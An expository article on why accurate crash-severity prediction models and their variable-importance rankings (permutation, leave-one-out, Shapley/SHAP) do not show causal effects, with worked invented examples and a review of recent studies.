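# Prediction and Causation in Accident Data: Why an Accurate Model Does Not Show Which Variables Matter

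## Accident records and the two questions asked of them

Road agencies gather police crash reports into databases, where each row, called an accident record, describes one reported crash. Researchers use these records for prediction and for causal analysis. Prediction means estimating an outcome, such as injury severity, from the other facts in the record. Causal analysis means working out how the outcome would change if somebody changed one of those facts. The two share data, software and much of their vocabulary, but a model can predict accurately and still be wrong about causes.

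Mannering and Bhat note in *Analytic Methods in Accident Research* (2013) that crash analysis has long influenced road design, vehicle design and safety regulation. Confusing prediction with causation can therefore lead to bad decisions. Many studies train a model to predict injury severity, rank the variables by how much the model relies on them, and call the top ones influential. The ranking often uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the variables. A road authority that takes "influential" to mean "worth changing" has moved from prediction to a causal claim without any new evidence.

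An invented but ordinary accident record might describe a car that left a rural two-lane road in snow on a January evening and hit a tree. The speed limit was 55 mph, and the officer estimated the car's speed at 50. The driver, aged 34, was wearing a seat belt. The airbag opened, an ambulance took the driver to hospital, and a tow truck removed the car. An emergency dispatcher with a thousand such records might ask how severe the next crash of this sort is likely to be. A highway engineer with the same records would want to know what would have made the January crash less severe, such as a lower speed, a barrier in front of the tree, or salt on the road.

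### What the police write down

American states design their own crash forms. The *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria*, a voluntary guideline from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists a minimum set of variables describing the events, vehicles and people in a crash. NHTSA first issued it in 1998 and published the sixth edition in 2024.

Most severity studies try to predict a five-level injury code. K stands for a fatal injury, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. A crash takes the code of its worst-hurt person, so a crash with only O codes counts as "property damage only". The word "suspected" is there because a police officer, usually without medical training, makes the judgment at the roadside. Researchers often merge the five levels into two, with K and A as "severe"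 and the rest as "not severe".

The other fields refer to different moments, and their timing matters for both questions.

| Moment | Typical fields |
|---|---|
| Before the impact | Weather, light, road surface, speed limit, curve or junction, driver's age, seat belt, estimated speed |
| During the impact | Object struck, angle of collision, rollover, airbag deployment, ejection from the vehicle |
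| After the impact | Injury code, ambulance transport, towing, damage, traffic citations |

The officer fills in all of these fields after the crash, including those that describe what happened before it. The officer may estimate speed from skid marks, witnesses or the state of the wreck. If the estimate is based on the wreck, the severity of the crash has influenced the recorded speed, which is meant to describe conditions before the crash.

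A prediction can use only information that is available when it is made. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, calls this ex-ante availability and gives the example of wine. The barrel helps to explain a wine's quality afterwards, but it can't be used in a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, ambulance transport would predict a severe injury code very well, because severe injuries bring ambulances, but a dispatcher who has yet to send one cannot use it. The engineer would leave it out for a different reason, which is that sending fewer ambulances would not make crashes less severe.

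### How to score a prediction

Here, a model is a rule that takes some fields of a record, called features, and returns a prediction, typically the probability that the crash is severe. Researchers fit the rule to one part of the data, the training set, and check it on a part they have held back, the test set, because a flexible enough rule can reproduce its training data perfectly and still fail on new cases. *Statistical Modeling* (2001) describes an early example from the statistician Leo Breiman's years as a consultant. He and his colleagues tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, using five years of data for training and two for testing. On the test data, the false-alarm rate was too high for practical use.

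Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly. It is easy to misread when one outcome is rare. If 30 of the 1,000 crashes in a test set are severe, a model that always predicts "not severe" is 97% accurate but identifies none of the severe crashes.

Recall is the share of severe crashes that a model flags as severe. The constant answer has a recall of zero, so it is useless for identifying them. A second model that flags 100 of the 1,000 crashes, including 24 of the 30 severe ones, has a recall of 80%. However, its 76 false alarms and 6 missed crashes lower its accuracy to 91.8%, compared with 97% for the constant answer.

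Both figures depend on the cut-off at which a probability counts as "severe". AUC avoids the need to choose one. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off varies, and it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen severe crash higher than a randomly chosen non-severe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Giving every crash the same score results in an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

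Breiman used medical data to compare two models with a constant prediction. Of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 died, so predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, lowered the error only to 17.4%, while a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) lowered it to 12.3%. Without the baseline, the regression's accuracy of 82.6% would have looked respectable.

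All these scores compare predictions with outcomes in cases that nobody interfered with. The engineer's question concerns interference.

### Observing a speed and setting one

Y is the event that a crash is severe, and X is the car's speed. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of a severe outcome among crashes in which the car happened to be travelling at speed x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of a severe outcome if an intervention, such as a speed limiter, set every car's speed to x. The causal effect of one speed compared with another is the difference between their "do" probabilities.

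Whether the two kinds of probability agree depends on what causes what, which researchers draw as a causal graph: a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, without loops. A small one for crashes has four variables and five arrows:

- weather → speed
- weather → severity
- speed → severity
- weather → police report
- severity → police report

Drivers slow down in snow. Snow and higher speed each make a crash worse when the other is held fixed. The last two arrows concern whether the crash gets into the database. Here are 1,000 invented crashes that fit the graph, including those the police never hear about.

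| Weather | Speed | Crashes | Severe | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Slow | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Dry | Fast | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Snow | Slow | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Snow | Fast | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Of the 500 fast crashes, 26 are severe, the same number as among the 500 slow crashes. On its own, speed therefore has no relation to severity, and a model with speed as its only feature could do no better than giving the same answer for every crash. Yet in either kind of weather, fast crashes are more often severe. Weather is a confounder, a common cause of speed and severity. Slow crashes happen mostly in snow, and the harm done by the snow hides the benefit of the low speed.

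To find the effect of setting the speed, one keeps the weather at its overall mix instead of the mix that goes with each speed:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | x, w) · P(w | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, w) · P(w)

Both sums run over the kinds of weather w, and only the weights differ. Half of all the crashes happen in snow, so the second formula gives (4% + 10%) / 2 = 7% for fast and (2% + 6%) / 2 = 4% for slow. The causal effect is three percentage points, where the raw comparison gave zero. (The sum treats the 1,000 crashes as a fixed set, although slower driving would also prevent some of them.)

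If the question is how much snow worsens crashes, speed becomes a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. Severe crashes make up 3.6% of crashes in dry conditions and 6.8% of those in snow, a total effect of 3.2 percentage points. With speed held fixed, the gap is wider, four points among slow cars and six among fast ones, because the comparison leaves out the benefit of people slowing down in snow. A winter-maintenance department deciding whether to clear a road wants the total effect, so adjusting for speed would mislead it.

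The counts in the table do not determine which role a variable has. Suppose the first column instead recorded whether another vehicle had run into the car from behind, and that this happens more often to slow cars. Every count could stay the same, but the column would now hold a consequence of speed, a mediator. With no confounder left in the graph, the raw comparison would correctly give the total effect of speed, which would be zero instead of three points. The arrows in the graph have to come from an experiment or from knowledge of how crashes happen.

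Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the "do" notation, treats this as a general limit. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he ranks questions on a three-rung ladder (association, intervention and counterfactuals) and cites a theorem that questions on one rung can't be answered without information from that rung or a higher one. Answering policy questions therefore requires experimental data or assumptions that stand in for it. Strictly, "what would have made this crash less severe?" belongs on the third rung because it concerns a single event that has already happened, while comparing average severity under two speeds requires only the second.

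Whether a crash is reported to police can depend on both the weather and its severity, which makes reporting a collider, a common effect of two other variables. Suppose that officers record every crash in dry weather and every severe crash in snow, but only half of the minor crashes in snow. The database then holds 34 severe and 233 minor crashes in snow, so 12.7% of its snow crashes are severe, although the true figure is 6.8%. The apparent effect of snow grows from 3.2 to about 9 percentage points. Even if snow had no effect on severity, this underreporting would make snow crashes look more severe. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because minor crashes in snow would still be underreported.

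### Two cultures of modelling

Statisticians argued about the purpose of models long before crash researchers took up machine learning. In the best-known version of the argument, Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. He put 98% of them in the first, which assumes that a particular random process produced the data, estimates its parameters and checks the fit. The other 2% treat the process as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on a test set. Breiman belonged to the second culture and thought the first had produced irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

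He still wanted to understand the data. He answered the complaint that forests are black boxes with a measure of variable importance, which is how much the error rises when one variable's values are shuffled among the held-back cases. On the hepatitis data, the method picked out two variables, numbers 12 and 17. He concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data, which is close to the rationale for severity studies that rank their features.

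In Breiman's own results, variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated. Either one alone gave a forest an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better, so the importance scores could not show which of the two a doctor should treat, if either. Breiman also described what he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the best while implying that different variables are important. Averaging over many models makes a ranking more stable, but the ranking still reflects association rather than causal effect.

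Pearl at first took the two cultures to be descriptive and causal modelling, but when he reread the paper in 2020, he decided that both were descriptive, one interpretable and the other not. He quotes two replies published with the original, in which David Cox wanted descriptions that are "potentially causal" and Bradley Efron wrote that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient". Pearl sees no harm in using an uninterpretable method for estimation once a causal model has determined which quantities to estimate.

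Shmueli supplied the definitions that Breiman's paper lacked. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling applies a model or algorithm to data in order to predict new observations. She finds four differences between them. An explanatory model stands for a causal function, a predictive one for an association. The first starts from theory and the second often from the data. The first looks back at hypotheses already stated, while the second looks forward to new cases. The fourth difference concerns error, and it has a formula. For a new case with features x, the expected squared error of a prediction is

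Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

where f̂ is the fitted model. The first term is noise that no model removes. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and the last term from estimating it on a limited sample. Explanatory work tries above all to keep the bias small. Predictive work minimises the sum, and may accept a wrong model if that makes the estimates steadier. A road feature with a real but small effect on severity can thus drop out of the best predictive model because estimating its effect adds more error than it removes.

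The same regression equation can be used for prediction or for causal inference, but the two uses have different problems. The sociologist Paul Allison put omitted variables first in *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis* (2014). Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with the included ones can invalidate a causal conclusion, as omitting weather did in the snow example. A forecaster who leaves it out only misses a chance to predict better. Missing values also differ, because a blank can help a forecaster. If drivers in hospital give no statements, for example, an empty statement field might predict severe injury well. Allison grants that a correct causal model would probably hold up better over time and in new populations, but forecasters seldom have one and need their predictions now.

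Road-safety researchers faced this problem at about the same time. *Investigation of a New Approach for Representing Traffic Volumes* (2008), a report on crash forecasting, acknowledges that accident prediction models are good at finding correlations but "cannot give definite safety effects of countermeasures". It accepts only crash reconstruction and careful before-and-after studies as proof of causation, and both are impractical on large data sets. This standard is stricter than Pearl's, which also accepts estimates that rest on stated assumptions.

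In November of that year the Federal Highway Administration and the Transportation Research Board held a two-day workshop on crash data modelling. According to the Board's *Future Directions in Road Safety Research*, the participants were to explore new directions in modelling and develop a research programme that would give explanations of crash causation a theoretical foundation. A related white paper argued that safety models would not advance much further unless they relied more on the principles behind crash causation. The Board published the discussions as *Theory, Explanation, and Prediction in Road Safety*.

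Some later work tried to supply that theory. The Federal Highway Administration's *Understanding the Causative, Precipitating, and Predisposing Factors in Rural Two-Lane Crashes* (2018) separates the precipitating events that lead directly to a crash from the predisposing factors that make one more likely, and compares the data needed to study each with the data available. For the precipitating events, the researchers used the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, whose investigators visited crash scenes and compiled photographs and written narratives.

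## Proofs and counterexamples: how importance and influence come apart

### One table, two directions of cause

Here are 1,000 invented crashes with two columns, the recorded speed (X) and the injury outcome (Y).

| Recorded speed | Crashes | Severe | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Slow | 800 | 40 | 5% |

Suppose officers in one county copy each car's speed from its event data recorder, which stores data from the last seconds before an impact. Speed then affects injury, so the graph is X → Y. If speed and injury have no common cause, holding every driver to the slow speed would reduce the severe share from 8% to 5%.

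Officers in a neighbouring county guess the speed from the wreck and the injuries, so the graph there is Y → X. They write "fast" for half of the 80 severe crashes and for 160 of the 920 others, which gives the same table. Changing every record to "slow" would leave the severe share at 8%.

This is not a trick of the numbers. Any joint distribution of two variables factors in both orders:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

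so either arrow could have produced it. The expected error of a model f is

E[L(Y, f(X))] = Σ P(x, y) · L(y, f(x))

where the loss L is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. The sum contains the joint distribution and the model, but no arrows. A model that ranks crashes by recorded speed has an AUC of 0.66 in both counties, and any other model would also score the same in both. More records would pin down P(x, y) more precisely and still leave the direction open. Even perfect accuracy would not settle it, because if Y were an exact copy of X, either could be the original.

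With three or more variables, some graphs imply independences that the data can contradict, and algorithms that search for graphs rely on this. Usually several graphs remain consistent with the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives four structures for a pair of features that all share the same distribution: the first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, a hidden variable causes both, or each influences the other in a loop.

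Data collected after an intervention can distinguish between such graphs, because the intervention changes the distribution differently under each, but a test set held back from the same database can't.

### An airbag that predicts severe injury and prevents it

Confounding can also make a protective device look dangerous. Airbags open when sensors detect a violent deceleration, so the energy of a crash affects both whether the airbag opens and how severe the injuries are. These 1,000 crashes are invented too.

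| Crash energy | Airbag | Crashes | Severe | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Deployed | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| High | Not deployed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Low | Deployed | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Low | Not deployed | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Of the 260 crashes with a deployed airbag, 74 are severe, or 28.5%. Of the 740 without one, 46 are severe, or 6.2%. Yet the airbag goes with fewer severe injuries at both levels of energy. Keeping the energy at its overall mix of 20% high and 80% low gives

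- with airbag: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%
- without airbag: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

If energy is the only confounder, deployment prevents four severe outcomes per 100 crashes. Without a column for energy, the best possible model predicts a severe outcome in 28.5% of crashes where the airbag deploys and 6.2% of crashes where it doesn't. These predictions are correct, so a dispatcher who hears that an airbag has opened has good reason to send an ambulance. But a regulator who removed airbags because of these figures would raise the share of crashes with severe outcomes from 12% to 14%.

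### Three ways to score importance

Severity studies mostly use three kinds of score.

Permutation importance is the shuffling method that Breiman introduced with random forests. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it through two expected losses for a fixed model f, where X₁ is the variable of interest and X₂ stands for all the others:

e_orig = E[L(Y, f(X₁, X₂))]

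e_switch = E[L(Y, f(X₁′, X₂))]

Here X₁′ is the value of X₁ from another, randomly chosen record. The swap keeps the overall mix of values but makes the variable useless for predicting this record's outcome. The score is the ratio e_switch / e_orig, or sometimes the difference. A ratio of 2 means the swap doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable.

Leave-one-out importance removes the variable and trains again:

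R*₋ⱼ − R*

where R* is the lowest expected loss that the chosen type of model can reach with all variables, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest it can reach without variable j. Because the score compares two models, Fisher and colleagues point out that it does not measure how much either of them relies on the variable.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For p variables,

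φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other variables, and v(S) is the worth of S, such as the accuracy a model reaches with those variables. The formula gives the average rise in v when j is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the variables one at a time. It is the only rule with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable variables get equal shares, a variable that never changes v gets zero, and if two worth functions are added together, each variable's shares add too.

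The three scores below are for the airbag data, with squared error as the loss and the true probabilities as the model's predictions.

| Score | Airbag | Crash energy |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation (ratio) | 1.02 | 1.65 |
| Leave-one-out (rise in squared error) | 0.0002 | 0.0117 |
| Shapley (share of the total reduction in error) | 23% | 77% |

The airbag's leave-one-out score is very low, even though the airbag cuts the severe share by more than a quarter, because the airbag column adds little accuracy once the model has the energy. Its Shapley value is higher, but nearly 98% of that credit comes from the order in which the airbag enters first and acts as a proxy for the missing energy column. The credit therefore mostly reflects the airbag's use as a signal of danger, with very little for the protection it provides. None of these scores shows whether a variable raises or lowers the risk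 of injury, so a device that injured people as often as the airbag saves them could have the same permutation score.

Another good model may rely on different variables. Fisher and colleagues measure Breiman's Rashomon effect by taking all models of a given type whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's, and reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among them. In the airbag data, a model that uses energy alone, and so does not rely on the airbag, has an error only 0.3% higher than the full model's. Reporting a range is better than giving a single ranking, because a narrow range shows that the score does not depend on one analyst's choices. But the range cannot distinguish between the two counties, because the set of good models would be the same in both.

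### Variables that rank high without being causes

The Shapley value can rank a variable that has no effect on the target above every real cause. Ma and Tourani (2020) prove this with five variables in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*. A, B and C are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. The target T is their sum plus noise of the same variance, and S is the same sum plus separate noise. S neither causes T nor results from it. In crash data, S might be the repair bill, which shares causes with the injuries, such as speed and the angle of impact, but lowering the bill would not reduce the injuries.

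The worth of a subset is the R² of a linear regression of T on the variables in it, which is the share of the variance in T that they explain. A, B and C each explain 1/4 alone, while S explains 9/16 because it is a noisy version of the whole sum. The table shows the average rise in R² when each variable is added to the regression, by its position in the order.

| Position | S | A (same for B and C) |
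|---|---|---|
| First | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Last | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.255 | 0.165 |

S ranks highest even though adding it to a model that already has the three causes leaves R² at 3/4. Dropping A from the full model would lower R² by 1/8. An analyst who kept only the highest-ranked variables would therefore keep S, which is redundant, and lose a cause.

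In another of their examples, a variable acts on the target only through two others. Its importance score is 0.219, higher than the combined score of the two direct causes (0.181). That variable is at least a cause, but the ranking does not show that its whole effect passes through the variables below it. Ma and Tourani describe these as possibility results and leave open how often real data behave this way. The examples refute the general rule that a higher score means a stronger cause, but they do not show that any particular published ranking is wrong.

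Colliders produce a different error. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The prior probability of diabetes is 15%, and breakfast has no influence on it. After an average breakfast of 60 grams, a reading of 129 is midway between the levels expected with and without the disease, so the probability stays at 15%. After 110 grams, 129 is exactly the level expected without the disease, and the probability drops below 0.01%. A model correctly uses breakfast in this way, but the Shapley value then makes a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

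The same problem can arise in crash models that include consequences of an injury. Suppose ambulance crews take older drivers to hospital as a precaution. Among the drivers they transport, old age would then be evidence against severe injury, regardless of how age affects the body in a crash.

Martin and Haufe repair the score by intervening on the other variables instead of observing them. They replace each comparison with E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)], which gives breakfast a score of zero. The calculation requires a causal graph, which they say cannot generally be inferred from observations alone. The new score removes collider bias but not confounding, because Xⱼ itself is still treated as observed. In the airbag data, the term for the airbag on its own would still be the misleading contrast between 28.5% and 6.2%.

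### Four kinds of irrelevance

Much of the confusion comes from the word "important", and it is easier to define what makes a variable unimportant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) do this in *Null importance*, where they distinguish four kinds of irrelevance and split the statistical kind in two.

| Kind | Variable Xⱼ is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never changes when only Xⱼ changes |
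| Statistical, marginal | Y is independent of Xⱼ |
| Statistical, conditional | Y is independent of Xⱼ once all other features are known |
| Risk-based | The best model without Xⱼ has as low a loss as the best model with it |
| Causal | P(Y \| do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x |

Only the causal definition contains the do-operator. The functional definition concerns only the model, and the others concern the distribution, which is the same in both counties.

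Functional and conditional irrelevance agree if the features determine the outcome exactly, the function is smooth enough, and the other features do not determine Xⱼ. Crash data do not meet the first condition, because two crashes with identical records can cause different injuries. Risk-based and conditional irrelevance agree if the model class is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and the expected loss is lowest only when the model predicts those probabilities exactly.

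For causal questions the key condition is randomization. If chance alone decides the value of Xⱼ, nothing else can influence both Xⱼ and the outcome, so

P(Y | Xⱼ = x) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x))

and marginal irrelevance becomes the same as causal irrelevance. Two smaller requirements are that the outcome observed at value x is the one an intervention to x would bring about, and that every value under study actually occurs. Randomization secures the equation by the way the values arise, so nobody has to know the rest of the graph. Drivers, weather and crash physics do not assign values by lottery, and a police database offers no such guarantee.

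Raskutti and colleagues add counterexamples for cases where the conditions fail:

- **A mediator.** X causes M and M causes Y, with no noise. Changing X changes Y, yet X adds nothing once M is known. A leave-one-out score would give zero to a real cause.
- **A duplicate.** X₁ and X₂ are identical, and the model averages them. The output depends on both, but either one can go without loss.
- **A limited model.** The outcome is X₁², and the data also contain a column X₂ that holds this square. X₂ adds no information, but a linear model needs it, so removing it raises the error.
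- **An interaction.** Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin alone is independent of Y, while the two together determine it.

The coins also show a limit of the causal definition, because large effects can cancel and leave an average effect of zero. Setting one coin leaves the chance of Y = 1 at one half, so the coin is causally irrelevant by that definition, even though turning it over would reverse the outcome every time.

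They also ran simulations with ten kinds of data, each with 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. In one, the other six features were noisy copies of hidden variables, and only the hidden variables affected the outcome. All six were relevant in the functional, statistical and risk-based senses but causally irrelevant. Long skid marks similarly reflect high speed and go with bad crashes, but removing them from the road would not make anyone safer.

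### Causal Shapley values

Shapley values can also explain the prediction for a single record, which is what the SHAP software is best known for. Each feature then gets a share of the gap between that prediction and the average prediction. In the airbag data, the average is 12% and the full model predicts 40% for a high-energy crash with a deployed airbag, so the gap is 28 percentage points. Dividing it requires a value for the case where only one of the two features is known, and there are three main ways to fill in the other.

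The conditional version averages over records that share the known value. Among crashes with a deployed airbag, the average prediction is 28.5%. The marginal version fills in the unknown feature from all records regardless, as if airbags and energy were unrelated. The causal version, from Heskes and colleagues, sets the known feature by intervention:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

and lets the other features respond as the causal graph dictates. With the arrow running from energy to airbag, setting the airbag leaves the energy at its usual mix, while setting the energy changes how often airbags open.

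| Version | Prediction, only airbag known | Prediction, only energy known | Airbag's share | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 28.5% | 41.0% | +7.7 points | +20.3 points |
| Marginal | 10.0% | 47.4% | −4.7 points | +32.7 points |
| Causal | 10.0% | 41.0% | −1.5 points | +29.5 points |

For the same model and the same crash, the airbag's share can therefore be positive or negative, depending on a setting that a severity study may not report.

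Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that dropping a feature calls for unconditional averages, contrary to the theory behind SHAP, although the software often used them anyway as an approximation. Their reasoning fits the aim of explaining an algorithm, because anyone can change one input to a program while leaving the others alone, so the links between features in the outside world do not matter.

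Heskes and colleagues answer that this leaves out indirect effects. They trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington and compared an October day with a December day. Both days were about 13°C, and the model made similar predictions for them. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for both days, crediting temperature. Causal values also credited the season, because it influences temperature, and so reflected that 13°C is mild for December and cool for October. Their method can also split each variable's share into a direct and an indirect part. In the airbag example, energy's 29.5 points are the sum of a direct part of +32.7 and an indirect part of −3.2. The indirect part is negative because a high-energy crash also opens the airbag, which protects the driver.

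All this requires a causal graph first. If somebody drew the arrow backwards, from airbag to energy, the airbag's causal share would become +4.5 points with the same data and model. Heskes and colleagues need only a rough causal order instead of a full graph, plus a judgment about whether features at the same level share a hidden cause or influence one another. This knowledge must still come from outside the data, because their four causal structures all produce the same distribution, so the data cannot show which one is right.

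Even with the right graph, the formula averages the model's prediction, f(X), not the outcome Y. A model trained without the energy column predicts 28.5% whenever an airbag has opened. Its causal Shapley value for the airbag is +16.5 points, the whole gap from the average, whatever the graph. This value correctly describes the model, whose prediction rises when an airbag has opened. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) uses "causal" in the same narrow sense, to mean the effects of a model's inputs on its output.

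A causal Shapley value of zero is also weak evidence that a feature has no effect on the average prediction. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature gets a score of zero if setting it never changes the average prediction, whatever other features are set. But a score can also be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to using Shapley values to measure feature importance at all. They call the choice between conditional and marginal values a catch-22. Conditional values can credit a feature that the model does not use, merely because it correlates with one that the model does use. Marginal values require predictions for impossible records, such as one in which a column defined as the product of two others no longer equals that product.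 The model was not trained on such records, so its predictions for them are close to arbitrary. Other researchers exploited this weakness to build models that discriminate on real records but look fair under SHAP.

A variable's importance also depends on which columns the database includes. If crash energy were recorded twice under different names, the airbag's share of the total reduction in error would fall from 23% to 16%, even though the crashes and the predictions were the same. Crash data contain many near-duplicates, such as speed limit and road class.

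Kumar and colleagues also show that a high Shapley value is a poor guide to what to change, even when the goal is only to change the model's prediction. Take f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a Shapley value of +2 there. Somebody who wanted a higher prediction might raise x further, but the function peaks at x = 1, so any change lowers the prediction. The Shapley value compares the current prediction with the average over other records, not with the prediction at a proposed new value of x.

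### When an importance score has a causal reading

None of this means that importance scores never carry causal information. Fisher and colleagues prove that the permutation importance of a yes-or-no variable can be written in terms of its causal effects. When the loss is squared error and the model equals the true conditional probability, the link is short enough to write out:

e_switch − e_orig = P(X = 1) · P(X = 0) · (E[τ² | X = 1] + E[τ² | X = 0])

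Here τ is the causal effect of X among cases with the same values of the other features. For the airbag, τ is −10 points at high energy and −2.5 points at low energy. The formula gives 0.26 × 0.74 × (0.0071 + 0.0009) = 0.0015, which equals the rise in the full model's error when the airbag column is shuffled. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that most such scores lack a causal interpretation, which limits their use in fields like public health.

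The equation holds only under several conditions. The other features must include every confounder of X and the outcome, and must leave out colliders and consequences of the outcome. If τ is to be the total effect, they must also leave out mediators. Both values of X must occur at every combination of the other features. If an airbag had opened in all 200 high-energy crashes, there would be no high-energy crashes without one to compare them with. The model must be close to the truth, and whether a crash is reported must not depend on its severity. Khademi and Honavar note that observational data cannot be used to test whether a confounder is missing.

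Even when every condition holds, the score differs from the effect τ. Squaring τ removes its sign, so the score doesn't distinguish protection from harm. The factor P(X = 1) · P(X = 0) shrinks when a variable is nearly always or nearly never present, so a rare but very effective barrier can rank below a common feature that has little effect. An analyst who trusts the conditions would do better to report τ, which the adjustment methods for a single variable estimate directly.

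Published work often skips these steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists three claims made in applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that the feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself. According to the taxonomy, no standard method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

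A full ranking is harder to justify than a single score, because each variable needs its own set of control variables. In the snow example, a model that contains both weather and speed has the right controls for estimating the total effect of speed, but not that of weather, because speed is a mediator. If speed ranks above weather, the ranking compares the total effect of speed with only part of the effect of weather.

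## Studies that rank variables by predictive importance

### Four recent studies of police records

*Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest recent ranking, based on six years of Ohio police reports on 1.4 million crashes and 2.3 million vehicles. The researchers removed fields that describe the aftermath, such as the number of deaths, and predicted whether anyone in a vehicle would die or suffer a suspected serious injury, which happened in roughly one vehicle in a hundred. Software tried 737 combinations of algorithm and settings on each of four samples of 55,000 vehicles. The researchers then put the 17 variables that the software selected in at least three samples into a logistic regression, which had an AUC of 84.9% on about two million vehicles held back for testing.

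Castellani and colleagues ranked the variables by average absolute SHAP value. Location (city, village or township) came first, followed by the posted speed limit and the officer's code for contributing circumstances. Alcohol, drugs and distraction ranked low. They call their selection of variables "causality-informed" but leave causal inference to future work. They still take the ranking as support for a policy that focuses on road design, speed management and vehicle safety more than on individual fault, and they suggest using the ranking to choose countermeasures for particular roads and age groups.

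Alcohol's low rank is weak evidence about how dangerous alcohol is. In a linear model with independent features, a yes-or-no variable with coefficient β that is present in a share p of the records has an average absolute SHAP value of

2 · p · (1 − p) · |β|

Officers reported alcohol for 3.3% of the Ohio vehicles, which makes the factor in front of |β| about 0.06. The factor is 0.5 for a variable present in half the records, so alcohol would need a coefficient nearly eight times as large to rank equally. The paper gives low prevalence as a possible reason for alcohol's low rank, and its plots show that alcohol strongly raises the predicted severity where it is present.

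Le (2026), in *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction*, used 503,475 British crash records from 2020 to 2024. All the crashes caused at least a slight injury, and 23.3% killed or seriously injured someone. The model, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, reached an AUC of 0.664. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 raised its recall from 35% to 60.5%, and its precision (the share of flagged crashes that were severe) at the lower cut-off was 33%. Influential variables included the speed limit, road class, darkness, the number of vehicles and whether a police officer attended.

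Le warns that SHAP values describe associations, some of which may reflect reporting habits, and are best used for screening. Le recommends roadside warning signs, alerts to traffic centres and better coordination of emergency services, which is mostly consistent with these limits. However, Le also claims in one passage that the SHAP analysis gives insight into the "mechanisms" of severe crashes, which goes beyond association.

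*Identifying policy-relevant traffic crash risk factors in Cheongju, South Korea* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew more specific recommendations from a weaker model. It used data on 19,071 crashes, with nine variables and four levels of severity. Its best model, a random forest, was 69.8% accurate. Always answering "minor" would have been slightly more accurate, because 70.5% of the crashes were minor. The forest did better than this constant answer on a score that combines precision and recall and gives all four levels equal weight, with 0.26 against about 0.21.

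Signal violations, the number of casualties and "failure to drive safely" made the largest SHAP contributions for fatal crashes. Lee and colleagues say that these values do not imply causation and that observational data limit their conclusions. They still call for stricter enforcement, mention red-light cameras, and want undivided roads treated as priority locations.

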